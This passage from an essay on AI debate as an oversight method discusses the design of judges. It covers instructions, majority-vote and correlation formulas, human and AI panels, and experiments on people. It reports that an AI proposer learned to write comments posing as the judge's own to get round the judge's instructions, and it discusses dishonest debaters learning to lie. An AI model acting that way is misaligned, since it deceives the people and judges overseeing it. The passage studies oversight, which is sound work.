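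The study's results are more varied than its title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. GPT-5.2 improved significantly when it had no assigned belief. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people really held their beliefs, while the models were instructed both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how the models handled these conflicting instructions.

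The judges in the study decided only the final verdict. They had no say over what was relevant, what to check or when to stop, so the study supports leaving the verdict to people more than it supports giving them control of the other rules.

The study offers some evidence about undecided debates. Of all the human judgments made after a debate, 61.3 percent were right. Of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0 percent were right, but they made up only 27.6 percent of the judgments. A designer who accepted only judgments with that much confidence would leave about 72 out of 100 cases undecided and get about 7 of the other 28 wrong.

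Kovařík and Carey mention that one could also test whether a debate has informed a judge by seeing whether the judge then does better in an exam. Carro and colleagues ran a similar test. After the debate, 89 people answered a different question about the same general topic, and 58.4 percent were right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

### Instructions for judges

A designer can narrow a judge's discretion with written instructions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell point out that choosing a format overlaps with choosing a judge, because the designer can tell the judge to penalise debaters who depart from the format. In Kovařík and Carey's terms, giving a judge instructions changes the value of J.

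The instructions that Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge in 2026 combined fixed rules with discretion. The judge had to ignore persuasive language and decide whether Alice's original answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Alice could use well-known undergraduate results without proof, but if she relied on an advanced result without proving it, the judge had to mark her solution as incorrect. The judge decided for itself which results were advanced.

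This rule makes it harder for Alice to win by inventing a theorem. But it conflicts with the instruction that Alice wins if her final answer is correct, since a correct solution may rely on a real theorem that she hasn't proved. Two judges could read the same solution and disagree only about whether a result belongs in an undergraduate course.

Telling a judge to ignore a tactic also doesn't ensure that the judge will. In debates without a critic, the judge's instructions warned about persuasive language, but the proposer still learned to write comments that posed as the judge's own. The warning apparently gave the judge little protection.

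Instructions may work better against mistakes that mostly go in one direction. Elasky and colleagues sorted their AI judges' errors into wrong approvals and wrong rejections. In 14 of 20 combinations of task, models and format, at least 70 percent of the errors were wrong approvals. A designer could respond with a stricter burden of proof, for instance by having software reject any program the judge hasn't tested on at least three inputs. This rule would suit their weakest judge less, because its errors were split about evenly.

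### Panels of judges

Several judges may use their discretion better than one. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If three judges each have a 59 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 63 percent of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when judges are right less than half the time. The people whose accuracy was still 44.4 percent after the debate would be right only about 41.6 percent of the time if they voted in threes.

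Carro and colleagues sorted people who had judged the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Most of these gains came from the debate, since individual judges in the experiments the groups came from were right about 59 percent of the time after it. Majority voting added about 4 points, roughly what the formula predicts.

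AI judges may gain less because they tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, and the best single judge 89.55 percent. The paper explains this with a formula for how much a panel's average error varies:

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 10 percent, a single judge has a variance of 0.09. Three judges reduce it to 0.03 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.078 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

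Letting human judges talk to each other did not make them more accurate in the 2026 study. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In a hybrid condition, each of 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The human judges' accuracy was 50.5 percent at the start, 54.3 percent after the debate and 57.1 percent after the discussion, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The researchers had told each model to argue for one of the two statements, so the discussion was in effect a second debate. The result is therefore weak evidence about panels in which people and AI models all try to find the right answer.

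Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority gave up their answer about half the time, while those in the majority rarely did. But in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers varied models and personas together, so they can't tell which made the difference.

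A designer who uses a panel therefore has good reason to build in a rule that the software collects every verdict before the judges see each other's. This preserves whatever independence the judges have and still allows a discussion afterwards.

### Experiments on people

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that researchers couldn't settle such questions by theory alone. They suspected that good enough judges would follow arguments they could not have invented and correct their own biases, while worse judges would reward debaters who confirmed their biases. If so, debate would work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition and said the threshold might vary widely between questions.

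The 2026 results don't show such a clear threshold. Human judges knew the least about the topics and improved, while several AI judges that knew more didn't. But the study measured what the judges knew beforehand, which isn't the same as their ability to weigh arguments.

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges". They drew an analogy with forecasting, where some amateurs consistently predict world events better than many professionals. Practice, brief training and teamwork all improve people's forecasts. Researchers would need to find out whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether they can recognise good judges without already knowing the right answers.

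One proposal is to use people as debaters as well as judges, so that experiments don't have to wait for better AI systems. The experimenters need to know the true answer, the false answer has to be plausible, and the judge has to be able to check some facts. The full argument must be too long to fit in the debate, since otherwise one debater could write out a proof.

The rules must also prevent the judge from catching the liar in a way that wouldn't work on an AI system. In the cat-or-dog game, for example, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. An honest player can do this easily, but a person who has to invent the details will struggle. An AI debater might not, so a judge who relied on this trick would make debate look safer than it is.

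Their own informal trials show how much one rule can matter. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson who could not ask questions freely. The layperson had misunderstood the question and chose the liar, and the honest debater never corrected the misunderstanding because he or she didn't know about it. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the transcript to other judges so that they would get fewer clues from the debaters' manner. Neither trial was a controlled experiment, but a designer who had kept the original format could not have discovered the problem from the verdict alone.

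Irving and Askell also warn against testing rules with debaters chosen at random. Honest debaters may win at first only because dishonest ones haven't yet learned to lie well. A fair comparison of hard-coded and judge-enforced rules would therefore give debaters time to practise under each set and measure how often the true answer wins once they have found its weaknesses.
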